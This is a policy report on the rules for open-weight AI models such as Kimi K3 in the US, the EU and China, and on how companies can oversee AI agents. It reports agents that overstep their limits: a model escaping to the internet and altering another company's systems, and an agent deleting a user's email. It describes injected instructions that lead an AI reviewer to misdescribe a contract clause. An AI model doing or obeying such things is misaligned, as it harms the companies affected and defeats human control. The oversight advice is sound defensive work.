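Parts of the Trump administration tried to restrict Chinese models a year before K3. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence. The department also circulated draft supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models, and security officials discussed an advisory to discourage companies from using them. Other officials, who wanted to keep regulation from stifling innovation, stopped all these efforts. By July 2026 some of those opponents had left the government, and K3 gave advocates of restrictions a new argument.

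On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese firms, and of using more of them in Thailand. He also accused it of distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale and switching its methods of access to avoid detection. Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

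As for the second accusation, Fable 5's answers could have shaped the last stages of K3's training, but hardly the long first stage. When K3 launched, the public had been able to use Fable 5 for only about eighteen days, three in June before the withdrawal and fifteen in July. Moonshot may also have copied earlier American models. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said that week that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT.

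Kratsios wrote that legitimate distillation plays "a vital role" in open innovation, but called large-scale covert copying unacceptable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for such copying. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) presents this distinction as a possible basis for punishing Chinese firms without restricting open weights in general.

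Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that some Chinese companies seemed certain to be added to the Entity List. In November the House committees were still recommending that the government penalize illicit copying, so they evidently considered its response inadequate.

A listing might also do less than its supporters expect, because the list restricts what Americans supply to a company. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for the firm to buy American chips and cloud services, and might frighten its customers, but it would not by itself make an existing copy of K3 illegal. Axios reported that a listing would effectively cut off unlicensed American access to a laboratory's models, but Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, is already on the list, and anyone can still download its GLM weights.

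The most unusual of the abandoned plans was an executive order that would have let American companies host a Chinese model only if they guaranteed its security and accepted liability for any breach. Taken literally, the guarantee would have amounted to a ban, because no available test can rule out a rare hidden trigger. With liability alone, a large cloud firm could have insured itself and charged customers a little more, while the pump maker, running K3 on its own server, might have decided that the saving was not worth the risk. American models can contain the same faults, so there would have been less reason to limit a liability rule to Chinese models if its purpose was to prevent breaches.

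David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, blamed the pressure on the leading closed laboratories, writing that they "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". A source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, AI laboratories or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models. Amodei denies that Anthropic ever advocated a ban.

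### What Washington had adopted by December

The first broad ban covered DeepSeek but not Moonshot. On 19 October the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and stop buying them. The order extends to affiliates and to other companies' products that use a DeepSeek implementation, but private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026)).

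DHS used a 2018 law on supply-chain security in federal purchasing, under which a council of agencies assesses a supplier and recommends exclusion. The Director of National Intelligence, DHS or the Pentagon can then issue an order for its own part of government. Crowell & Moring's *Off the Supply Chain* explains that contractors may have to remove the product too. A company that sells scheduling software to a federal agency therefore has to find out whether the software contains DeepSeek. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek's outputs is a harder case, and the seller would need legal advice.

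Separately, since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon may not sign, renew or extend contracts with companies on its list of Chinese military companies, according to Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm. This rule covers suppliers, but a contractor can download free weights without signing a contract with the model's developer. That is one reason some lawmakers want rules that name the models themselves.

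John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, has proposed the No Adversarial AI Act, which would ban all foreign adversaries' AI models from federal systems. The bill had not passed when he praised the DHS order against DeepSeek (Select Committee on the CCP, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026). Another bill, which Congress advanced in September, would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

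According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the House report of 20 November makes twelve recommendations. The committees want restrictions on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, an American open-weight programme, systematic evaluation of Chinese models and an "AI bill of materials", which lists the models inside a product. This list would help with faulty models from any country. The committees note that a company can adapt and rename a model and build it into a product without disclosing its origin. They compare the danger to that of Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace.

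The comparison fits a product that has K3 built deep into its code. It fits the pump maker's purchasing agent less well, because the harness is open and the company can connect another model in a day and retest it.

Federal purchasing rules can influence companies that they do not bind. A software firm that sells to both government and private customers may prefer to keep a single version of its product, without DeepSeek. *Washington's DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (The Star, 2026) reports that experts expect the DeepSeek ban to affect the choices of software firms and cloud providers. *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026), published in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that China's commerce ministry called the ban discriminatory and promised "all necessary measures" against actions that cause substantive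 harm.

### The June order and the August framework

The administration chose cooperation with American developers. Executive Order 14409, issued in June, called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine top models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system. That description is understandable, because the government used export controls against Anthropic the same month, which gave other developers a strong reason to volunteer.

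By early August the framework existed, but the White House did not plan to publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that companies can submit closed models for review on agreed security terms, and that nothing in the text should be interpreted as restricting open models once they are released. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reports that American companies' open-weight models are exempt from review. These accounts differ slightly, because the first would still allow a review of open models before release and the second would not. Without the text, people outside the process cannot confirm whether the framework allows such a review.

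One argument for the exemption is that Moonshot would never have volunteered for a review. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist on AI policy, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". If only American developers of open models submit to a review, only their releases are delayed, even though the government wants them to catch up with China. A 30-day wait is a small setback for Amazon, whose Ergo was already months behind the best closed models, but it could matter more to a start-up that depends on one release.

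Supporters also want to protect competition. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, observed that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competitors. Closed models usually reach a new level of capability first, so reviewers who examine them get some warning of what open models will be able to do a few months later. That warning helps defenders, but it doesn't show whether a particular open model has reached the same level.

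In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) objects that the reasons for reviewing a closed model apply equally to an open one. During a security test, a contractor's mistake let Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet, where it altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting the new model from tests just because everyone will be able to download it.

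The objection is stronger than he puts it, because published weights can't be recalled. If reviewers miss a fault in a closed model, its provider can still correct it after release. A review can keep an open model's dangerous capability from spreading only if it happens before the weights are published. If a government has too few staff to review every model, it should therefore start, among equally capable models, with those whose weights are about to become public.

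Opponents reply that testing safeguards is pointless because attackers will remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can get around a closed model's safeguards too. That is true, but the provider of a closed model can still watch for misuse and close accounts. A better answer is to test the model without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in 2025, because a model that cannot do serious harm without them is reasonably safe to publish.

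### Anthropic's proposals and the open letter

On 27 July, three days after the open letter, Anthropic published three proposals to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, act against industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models.

Chip controls are meant to address Amodei's main fear, that an authoritarian state will build the strongest models. He argues that China makes few advanced chips and cannot overtake the United States without American ones. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) counters that better algorithms increasingly make up for scarce computing power, and that the controls did not stop DeepSeek. Both may be right, because DeepSeek and Moonshot have come close to the best closed American models but have not overtaken them so far. If Kratsios is right about the GB300s, K3 is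 doubtful evidence for either side, because it would show what a Chinese firm can do with American chips.

The letter's signatories ask for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, but not for tighter controls on China. The two sides' commercial interests also differ. Nvidia would like to sell more chips abroad, while Anthropic would gain if its Chinese rivals had fewer chips.

They nearly agree on distillation. Amodei endorses the letter's request for targeted laws and contracts against unlawful copying, which is also close to Kratsios's position. Amodei adds that distillation needs far less computing power than training from scratch and lets Chinese firms partly evade the chip controls.

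Copying is hard to detect. Suppose a laboratory opens 20,000 accounts under false names and sends 500 requests a day from each. It collects 10 million answers a day, while each account looks like a busy programmer's. In PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*, Chan compared the search to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack", but thought that laboratories could do better by sharing information. For example, two providers might notice that the same payment details keep appearing at both. Detection has to come early because once a developer has trained a model on the answers and published it, sanctions can punish the firm but cannot remove what the model learned.

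The remaining disagreement is about testing, and it is narrower than the quarrel in July suggested. The letter calls for public investment in evaluation tools. By December, Huang himself was telling Congress that open and closed models should undergo rigorous evaluation. Amodei would make tests compulsory for the most capable models and exempt less capable ones from start-ups and universities. However, he does not specify a pass mark or explain who could block a release. Most of the letter's signatories could probably accept compulsory tests if developers were free to publish whatever the result, since the tests would then mainly produce information. If a regulator could refuse permission, developers would need a licence to publish weights, and many signatories would see that as the kind of restriction they oppose.

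Amodei accepts that testing has to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. He thinks China could cooperate on biological weapons, because Beijing does not want a pandemic either. MacCarthy would offer China access to the American market as an incentive, and hoped that safety talks due to begin in September would be a start.

Governments can take some useful measures without China's consent. In June the Washington research institute CNAS (2026) proposed that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release, and set testing practices for the cloud services that host such models. CAISI and AISI published results on K3's hacking skills a week after its launch, which suggests that a three-day deadline is demanding but not unreasonable. A bank that read such an assessment could install its software updates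 sooner.

### Where export controls still work

Export controls suit secret technology better than published technology. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, the Biden administration adopted a rule in January 2025 that controlled the weights of some advanced closed models but excluded published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. A year later, the Commerce Department wrote directly to Anthropic and required a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

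Hardware is the best chokepoint because running a model as large as K3 for many users, or training a successor, requires servers that a government can control. Unpublished weights are another chokepoint, since an American laboratory can still be subject to a licence requirement before it releases its next model, as Anthropic was.

A government can also regulate the firms through which people get models, although a ban on hosting inside the country falls under domestic law, not export control. Critics of such bans argue that only honest companies would obey them, because copies spread around the world in minutes. MacCarthy points out that most people get weights from Hugging Face or run them on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's servers, and that all of these companies are subject to American law. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends abandoning export controls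 that fail to achieve their aims and cause serious unintended harm, and it also advises policymakers to focus on the firms that provide access.

This would deter a casual user of K3, but it would do little to stop a criminal group with its own servers, or people sharing a small model that runs on a laptop. Hosts abroad would also keep serving customers there. Just Security, an American journal of law and security, published a similar judgement of export controls in general, that they can gain time and protect particular chokepoints but can no longer determine who leads in AI.

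The rules can also apply to what a model writes. An article in Just Security argues that frontier models can probably generate technical information that American law already controls, such as defence data, and that laws written for one exporter and one known recipient are poorly suited to this. An engineering company whose agent answers foreign customers' questions should therefore not assume that it can legally send an answer just because the model's weights are public.

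### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever those developers are based. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

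Open models are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The copyright policy and the summary of training data remain compulsory. K2-Horizon's Apache licence should qualify. K3's licence probably doesn't, because Moonshot requires a separate agreement from large firms that sell access to models, and the guidelines exclude licences that require separate commercial terms or restrict use above a certain scale.

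The exemption also does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter in use per token of data, so a model with 60 billion parameters in use, trained on 28 trillion tokens, just exceeds the threshold. Its developer must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, even if the weights are open.

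Training compute is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. A distilled model can be more capable than its training compute suggests, because much of the compute behind its abilities was used to train the teacher model. The Commission can address this by designating a smaller model as a systemic risk on other grounds.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models from before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but K3 and Ergo are too new to qualify. The Commission can also require a developer to withdraw or recall a model. This is a serious power over a closed service, but Moonshot could obey by taking K3 off its own pages, and every European company with a copy would still have it.

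A company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is large. The guidelines set the limit at one third of the computation used to train the original model. If the company does not know that figure, the limit is one third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk. Suppose the pump maker fine-tunes K3 on 5,000 past requests of 2,000 tokens each, or 10⁷ tokens in total. Counting all 2.8 trillion parameters, this takes 6 × 2.8 × 10¹² × 10⁷, or about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly one twenty-thousandth of that limit. A company that exceeded the limit would have to document only its own modification.

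This suits small businesses, but a modification far below the limit can still matter a great deal for safety, because a few hundred steps of training can remove a model's refusals.

Other parts of the Act regulate the finished system according to its use, whichever model it runs on. An agent that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan is high-risk, and its provider will have to manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Those duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices. Free and open-source software such as OpenClaw is mostly outside the Act until someone uses it for a regulated purpose.

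### China's policy

China's government wants the world to use Chinese open models. The State Council has called for an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and the House committees cite researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe combining cheap exports with an ecosystem that customers find hard to leave. An American congressional advisory body thinks the strategy is working. According to The News' *China’s open-source dominance threatens US AI lead*, the body argues that open models let Chinese firms stay close to the frontier with limited computing power, and that data from factories and logistics then improves the models.

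This policy could change. Uren reported in July that Beijing was apparently considering restricting exports of AI technology, including open weights. If it does, the pump maker might no longer be able to get free successors to its current model.

At home, China mainly regulates services. Under measures in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must follow content rules and, in many cases, file their models with the authorities. The measures don't apply to companies that use a model only for their own staff. Since September 2025, services have also had to label AI-generated content.

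China has both encouraged the use of agents and urged caution. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of intelligent devices and agents by 2027. When OpenClaw became popular in China in early 2026, a district of Shenzhen proposed subsidies for companies that built on it, while the central authorities reportedly warned government offices and state banks against installing it on work computers. The warning resembles the American approach to DeepSeek, but the concern was the harness and its permissions. OpenClaw works with both Chinese and American models.

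### What a company must do now

Most private companies still have light duties, which depend more on the task the model is used for than on whether its weights are open. The table is based on a pump maker with customers and suppliers on both sides of the Atlantic.

| What the company does | Under US law | Under EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Runs K3 for purchasing | No federal ban on private use; the company generally answers for orders its agent places | Tell people who deal with the agent that it is an AI, unless this is obvious; follow data-protection law |
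| Fine-tunes K3 on its own records | No general federal duty to register or test the result | No model developer's duties below one third of the original compute |
| Publishes the altered weights | Follow the original licence; check export rules if the training data includes controlled technical information | The same compute limit applies; above it, document the modification and meet the copyright and data-summary duties |
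| Uses the agent to rank job applicants | Discrimination law applies, as do some state AI laws | High-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 |
| Uses the agent on a federal contract | Comply with supply-chain exclusion orders, including the one on DeepSeek where it applies | Not applicable |

The duty to disclose has applied in the EU since August 2026, and a small company could easily overlook it. When the agent asks a sales clerk in Milan for a quote, the message should make clear that an AI is writing. One line in the email template is enough. A company that built the agent for itself counts as its provider under the Act, so it can't leave the disclosure to Moonshot. The company may also have to mark generated text in a form that machines can detect, though the Act makes exceptions for routine editing.

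California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. The pump maker's work on K3 uses far fewer. Sanctions on Moonshot would affect the pump maker sooner, because they could make it illegal to pay Moonshot for a service or a licence. A company that rents K3 from an American host would have less to change if that happened.

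Federal contractors have the most to check. DHS's *FAR Class Deviation 25-23* identifies the purchasing rules that forbid contractors to violate a supply-chain order. If the pump maker supplies a federal dam and its agent orders the valves with a DeepSeek model, the company might be using a banned product to perform the contract, even though no DeepSeek software reaches the dam. The company also has to check which models are built into the software it buys. Anysphere acknowledged in the spring that a new Cursor product was based on one of Moonshot's open models, so a manufacturer whose programmers use such tools may already depend on a Chinese model without its purchasing department knowing.

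## How companies choose between openness and oversight

The law leaves most private companies free to use any model, so their managers decide how closely to monitor agents. Openness and oversight conflict less inside a company than for a regulator, because a company that runs its own model can record everything its agent does and stop it at any time. But the company also takes on work that a closed provider would have done, and it may not have the staff to do it.

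### Who does the work of oversight

The table divides the work among the parties in the four arrangements for the purchasing agent.

| Duty | Closed model as a service | Closed model in an open harness | Hosted open model in an open harness | Self-hosted open model in an open harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Decide what the agent may read and do** | The company, within the provider's settings | The company | The company | The company |
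| **Record the agent's actions** | The provider | The company | The company | The company |
| **Notice a wrong order or payment** | The company | The company | The company | The company |
| **Screen requests for misuse, such as writing malware** | The provider | The provider | The host, if it offers this; otherwise the company | The company |
| **Find and correct faults in the model** | The provider | The provider | The company, unless the host agrees to do it | The company |
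| **Install security updates for the harness** | The provider | The company | The company | The company |
| **Retest the agent when the model changes** | The company, if it learns of the change | The company, if it learns of the change | The company, if it learns of the change | The company, which chooses the date |

A provider looks for misuse of its model, which is only part of what can go wrong. Anthropic may notice that a customer is using Claude to write malware, but it can't know that a pump manufacturer ordering more valves already has 300 in stock. Whichever arrangement the company chooses, someone there has to notice that the order is unnecessary.

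Companies with few staff benefit most from the provider's share of the work. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs before holidays and illness. A provider can spread that cost over thousands of customers. The pump maker could avoid most of the cost by running the agent only while its buyers are at work.

Closed providers also supply evidence for auditors. Mozilla notes that closed services come with security audits (SOC 2), terms for American health records (HIPAA) and zero data retention. A hospital that hosts its own model has to assemble the equivalent itself. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, based on a survey of 1,494 developers that it ran with Mozilla in May 2026, puts the rate of getting closed models into production at 54% for small businesses and 73% for large enterprises. For open models, the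 rates are 53% and 57%. The audit evidence may help explain why large companies do so much better with closed models, since they tend to have more people who must approve a new system, and those people like to see an audit report.

### What companies use

Companies used open models more in 2026 than in 2025, but estimates of the increase vary widely. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures commissioned a survey of about 400 American decision-makers, carried out between 8 and 26 September. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts open models at 19% of companies' usage, up from 11% a year earlier, and at 4% of their spending. Menlo has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter, so it has a financial interest in both sides of the question.

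Open models' share of tokens (19%) is higher than their share of spending (4%) because they are cheaper. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) gives Menlo's average prices as $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. If 19% of tokens are bought at the first price and 81% at the second, open models account for 4.2% of spending. Their low share of spending is therefore weak evidence that companies distrust them.

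The rise also looks smaller over a longer period. Menlo Ventures' previous report, *State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025), drew on about 500 decision-makers and found that open models' share had fallen from 19% to 11%. Open models have therefore only regained their 2024 share, though of a much larger total.

Platforms that pass requests on to models report much higher figures. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that the open-weight share of traffic at the data company Databricks rose from 7.3% to 30.9% in four months. More than 10,000 organisations use the gateway behind these figures (Le Monde Informatique, *IA en entreprise*, 2026). *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports an even steeper rise at Vercel, which hosts web applications. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) gives the highest share.

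| Whose use | Period | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| American companies, from Menlo's survey and estimates | September 2025 to September 2026 | 11% to 19% | 6% to 4% |
| Databricks customers | July to November 2026 | 7.3% to 30.9% | Not published |
| Vercel customers | December 2025 to August 2026 | 7% to 56% | Not published |
| OpenRouter customers | December 2025 to November 2026 | 31% to 78% | Just over a quarter at the end |

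These figures differ mainly because they cover different customers. People go to OpenRouter to compare models and switch between them, while a bank that has a contract with Anthropic has no reason to use it. Databricks calculates the open share only from models it hosts. Token counts also give agents the most weight. On OpenRouter in October, the average request from an agent contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person. A few companies with busy agents can therefore change the total substantially.

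Counts of companies and developers show less change. Half the developers in the SlashData survey used both kinds of model, 29% used only open ones and 21% only closed ones. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October, 44.8% of the American businesses that use Ramp for payments paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. Larger firms may be more cautious about open models. In January the investment firm a16z surveyed 100 of the world's 2,000 largest companies, and more than a third preferred closed models. Their technology chiefs cited faster improvement, a shortage of in-house talent and data security, according to The Decoder. The survey took place six months before Kimi K3 came out, so faster improvement may now be a weaker reason.

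American companies that choose an open model usually choose a Chinese one. Menlo estimates that Chinese models account for 89% of American companies' spending on open models, with Moonshot's Kimi alone accounting for 61%. But open models make up only 4% of these companies' total spending on models, so the Chinese share of the total is about 3.6%. On OpenRouter, American companies sent more than 30% of their tokens to Chinese models every week from 8 February until early July, with a peak of 46% (Quartz, 2026).

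None of the platform data shows how many companies host their own models, because a company that runs K3 in its own building sends nothing through OpenRouter. The nearest evidence is about customisation. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) reports Menlo's finding that 10% of AI developers train models further, up from 6% in 2025, and that 91% of those rely on outside partners. Companies that adapt a model entirely by themselves, as Huang's second premise suggests they should, are still rare.

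### The reasons companies give

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, used an internal gateway, a program that passes each request to a chosen model, to make the open models GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.7 the defaults for all its engineers. It moved routine work such as code review off OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models. Its AI spending fell by almost half while its token use kept growing, according to 凤凰网's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026). The same article describes Lindy, a 25-person start-up whose monthly AI bill had exceeded its payroll. After Lindy replaced Claude with DeepSeek V4 in June, its costs fell by about 95%, its success rate held steady and responses became slightly slower.

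Two suppliers of legal software have built products on Chinese open-weight models. Thomson Reuters adapted Alibaba's Qwen for document review, which it had previously done with Claude. Its chief technology officer, Joel Hron, said that deeply specialising a good open model can produce capable AI at lower cost. Harvey, a legal technology firm with OpenAI among its investors, trained its Tenet model on top of Kimi K3 and says that it beats Fable 5 on complex legal work (Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*). Harvey had a fair basis for comparison because it had earlier customised closed models, but it also has a commercial interest in the result.

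Law firms are regulated and owe clients confidentiality. One of them, Mishcon de Reya, says that it and others in its industry use both open-weight and closed models. Closed models are often better for general analysis and drafting. Open weights matter where data cannot leave the firm's environment, as with legally privileged documents, or where a regulator or court will want an audit trail. Of the companies described here, only Mishcon gives oversight as a reason to choose open weights, while the others talk about money and performance.

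The clearest restriction on an open agent is still the warning about OpenClaw that Chinese authorities reportedly gave state banks. A bank could follow that warning and still run an open model inside a more restricted program.

### Nadella's argument about insiders

Security departments use "insider risk" for the harm that people with legitimate access can do, whether by mistake, out of malice or because an attacker has tricked them. On 10 October 2026, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued that companies should treat advanced models as insider risks too, whether their weights are open or closed. Nadella (2026) notes in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that nobody can trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights. Companies nevertheless give these models sensitive data and let them take critical actions, and companies remain responsible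 for the results whatever assurances a provider gives.

Nadella's solution is to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". Ordinary software outside the model should determine what an agent can reach, and the model should be unable to change that software. No model should be the only check on its own work. He also warns against relying on one model to watch another, because a company can end up with "nested black boxes". He wants records that nobody can alter, continuous testing, prompt disclosure of failures and an emergency brake that lets an authorised person stop a model mid-task.

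Microsoft sells security software and cloud computing, so it would profit if companies took this advice. But a customer can check the central claim without trusting Microsoft, by testing whether an agent with a restricted password can open a forbidden file.

If Nadella is right, the choice between K3 and Claude matters less than it seemed in the July debate, because the company should contain whichever model it uses. Openness still helps meet one of his demands, that a company be able to reproduce how an outcome came about. With its own copy of the weights, the pump maker can rerun a disputed order a year later, although small random differences may remain.

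A fraudulent email that fools one human buyer may not fool the next, but 50 agents that run on the same model are likely to share the same weakness. If each is allowed to spend $15,000 a day, one successful email sent to all of them could cost the company $750,000. The company therefore needs a combined spending limit for all its agents as well as a limit for each one.

### Governance practices

Standards bodies had recommended much of this before Nadella. NIST, the American standards agency that includes CAISI, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework tells organisations to keep an inventory of their AI systems, record who is responsible for what, and make someone responsible for switching off a system that behaves in unintended ways. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security flaws, included "excessive agency" in its 2025 list for language models.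 It recommends giving a model fewer tools and narrower permissions, and having a person approve actions with serious consequences. OWASP's later list for agents adds the abuse of an agent's identity and privileges. In 2024 the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand jointly advised organisations to fully evaluate a new version of a model before putting it into service.

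The inventory should also name the model and version inside each product, like the "AI bill of materials" that the House committees recommended.

Each agent in the inventory needs a named owner, an employee who decides what it may do and is accountable for it. In *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, Neely (2026) points out that a company does not give an analyst signing rights over its treasury account just for being brilliant, because ability and authority are separate questions. He thinks most companies decide both with a single click when they install an agent.

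Each agent also needs its own account. If the purchasing agent logs in with a buyer's password, the records will not show whether the agent or the buyer placed an order, and the company cannot cut off the agent without locking out the buyer. Nadella said in Sydney in November that every agent and model should have its own identity, permissions and audit trail.

The company has to repeat its tests after every change to the system, including changes to the agent's instructions and tools. An extra sentence telling the agent to be helpful to suppliers could lead it to accept a request it had been set up to refuse. The company also needs to rehearse stopping the agent. When an agent was deleting Summer Yue's email, she could stop it only from a computer in another place. In a rehearsal, the owner would revoke the agent's password halfway through an order, check that nothing goes out afterwards,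 and see whether a colleague can finish the job from the records. The owner should also look for scheduled tasks that might restart the agent.

### Three tasks

The table applies these practices to three possible agents at the pump manufacturer. The limits and test sizes are only examples.

| | Reviewing confidential contracts | Issuing customer refunds | Testing the company's own software |
|---|---|---|---|
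| **Owner** | The company's lawyer | The customer service manager | The head of software |
| **What the agent's account allows** | Reading one folder and writing notes | Reading orders and refunding the card that paid | Full use of an isolated copy, with no route to the internet |
| **What a person must approve** | Sending anything outside the legal department | Refunds above $100, or a second refund to one customer | Any test on a system outside the copy |
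| **Test after a change** | 50 old contracts with known problem clauses | 300 past requests, including fraudulent ones | A program with 20 planted flaws |
| **How to stop it** | Close its account; the lawyer reads the contracts | Revoke its payment key; requests go to staff | Switch off the machines |

The company should probably review its contracts with a modest open model hosted on one machine without an internet connection. It has promised its suppliers to keep their prices secret, and it reviews too few contracts to need expensive hardware. A supplier could hide instructions in a draft for an AI reviewer to describe a harsh penalty clause as standard. The agent might then write misleading notes, but it could not send the contract anywhere, and the lawyer would still read the clause.

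If the contracts allowed an outside firm to process them and a closed provider agreed to keep no data, a closed model might be the better choice for very long documents. Mozilla cites a test in which models had to retrieve several facts scattered through a million tokens of text. Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89%, compared with 41% for the open DeepSeek V4-Pro. Few contracts are nearly that long, and both models now have successors, so the company should compare current models on its 50 old contracts before it decides.

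A hosted open model in an open harness is a good fit for handling refunds. Some of the strangers who send messages will lie, but the harness can enforce the limits whatever the model outputs. The work is also fairly simple. Dheeraj Pandey, chief executive of the support software firm DevRev, told Gillin that open and frontier models are almost equally accurate on his company's tests of such tasks. Other companies seem to be trying something similar. Customer support made up 13.3% of the AI spending that Kharazian could assign to a department in October, up from 0.8% in June, and he expects companies to favour cheap, fast models for this work.

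An agent's error rate could change which model a company chooses. Suppose the agent handles 3,000 refund requests a month, the average refund is $60, and an open model saves $400 a month compared with a closed one. If the open model wrongly approves seven more requests a month than the closed one, a difference of about 0.2 percentage points, the extra refunds would cost $420 and wipe out the saving. A test on 300 past cases is too small to detect that difference, so the company would have to compare the models on several thousand.

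For software testing, the best choice is probably a strong open model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, on rented machines that the company administers itself. Closed services often refuse this work, and a refusal halfway through would leave part of the pump controller's code unexamined. At the $80 an hour estimated earlier for servers large enough to hold K3, a 40-hour test would cost $3,200. The company would copy its code to the machines, disconnect them from the internet during the test, and erase them afterwards. It should also keep the model off its live network, where a capable hacking model would be especially dangerous.

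If a closed provider offered vetted customers a version without those refusals, the company should consider switching, because the best closed models outperformed K3 at writing exploits in July. It would then have to let the provider see its source code. The company should also postpone the test if its programmers have no time to fix the flaws the agent finds, because a list of unfixed flaws would mainly help someone who stole it.

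### A backup for a lost model

A company can use a closed model every day and keep an open one in reserve. The Stack's *Microsoft CEO warns over concentrated AI model dependency, “hollowed out” firms* reports that in June, days after Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Nadella called the ability to switch out a company's main model a test of its control and sovereignty. Whether a backup is worth its cost depends on how much an interruption would harm the company.

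Suppose losing its model costs a company $200,000 a day. A 19-day interruption, about as long as June's, would cost $3.8 million. Suppose also that an open backup costs $100,000 a year to maintain and would avoid 80% of this loss, or $3.04 million. On average, the backup pays for itself if the yearly chance of such an interruption exceeds 100,000/3,040,000, or about 3.3%, which is roughly once in 30 years. That threshold seems low, since a government has already forced the withdrawal of a leading model once this year.

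The answer depends on the assumptions, however. In June, most of Anthropic's customers could return to an older Claude model at no extra cost. If doing that alone would have avoided 70% of the loss, the open backup would avoid only another 10%, and an interruption would have to be much more likely to justify the backup.

| Situation | Loss the backup avoids | Yearly chance at which it pays |
|---|---|---|
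| No other fallback | $3,040,000 | 3.3% |
| The backup works only half the time | $1,520,000 | 6.6% |
| An older closed model already avoids 70% of the loss | $380,000 | 26% |
| The interruption costs only $5,000 a day | $76,000 | Never, with one interruption a year at most |

The pump maker's purchasing agent belongs in the bottom row, because a human buyer can take over its work for 19 days. A company that could not survive a loss of $3.8 million might reasonably pay for a backup even if the chance of that loss were below 3.3%, as people do when they insure a house.

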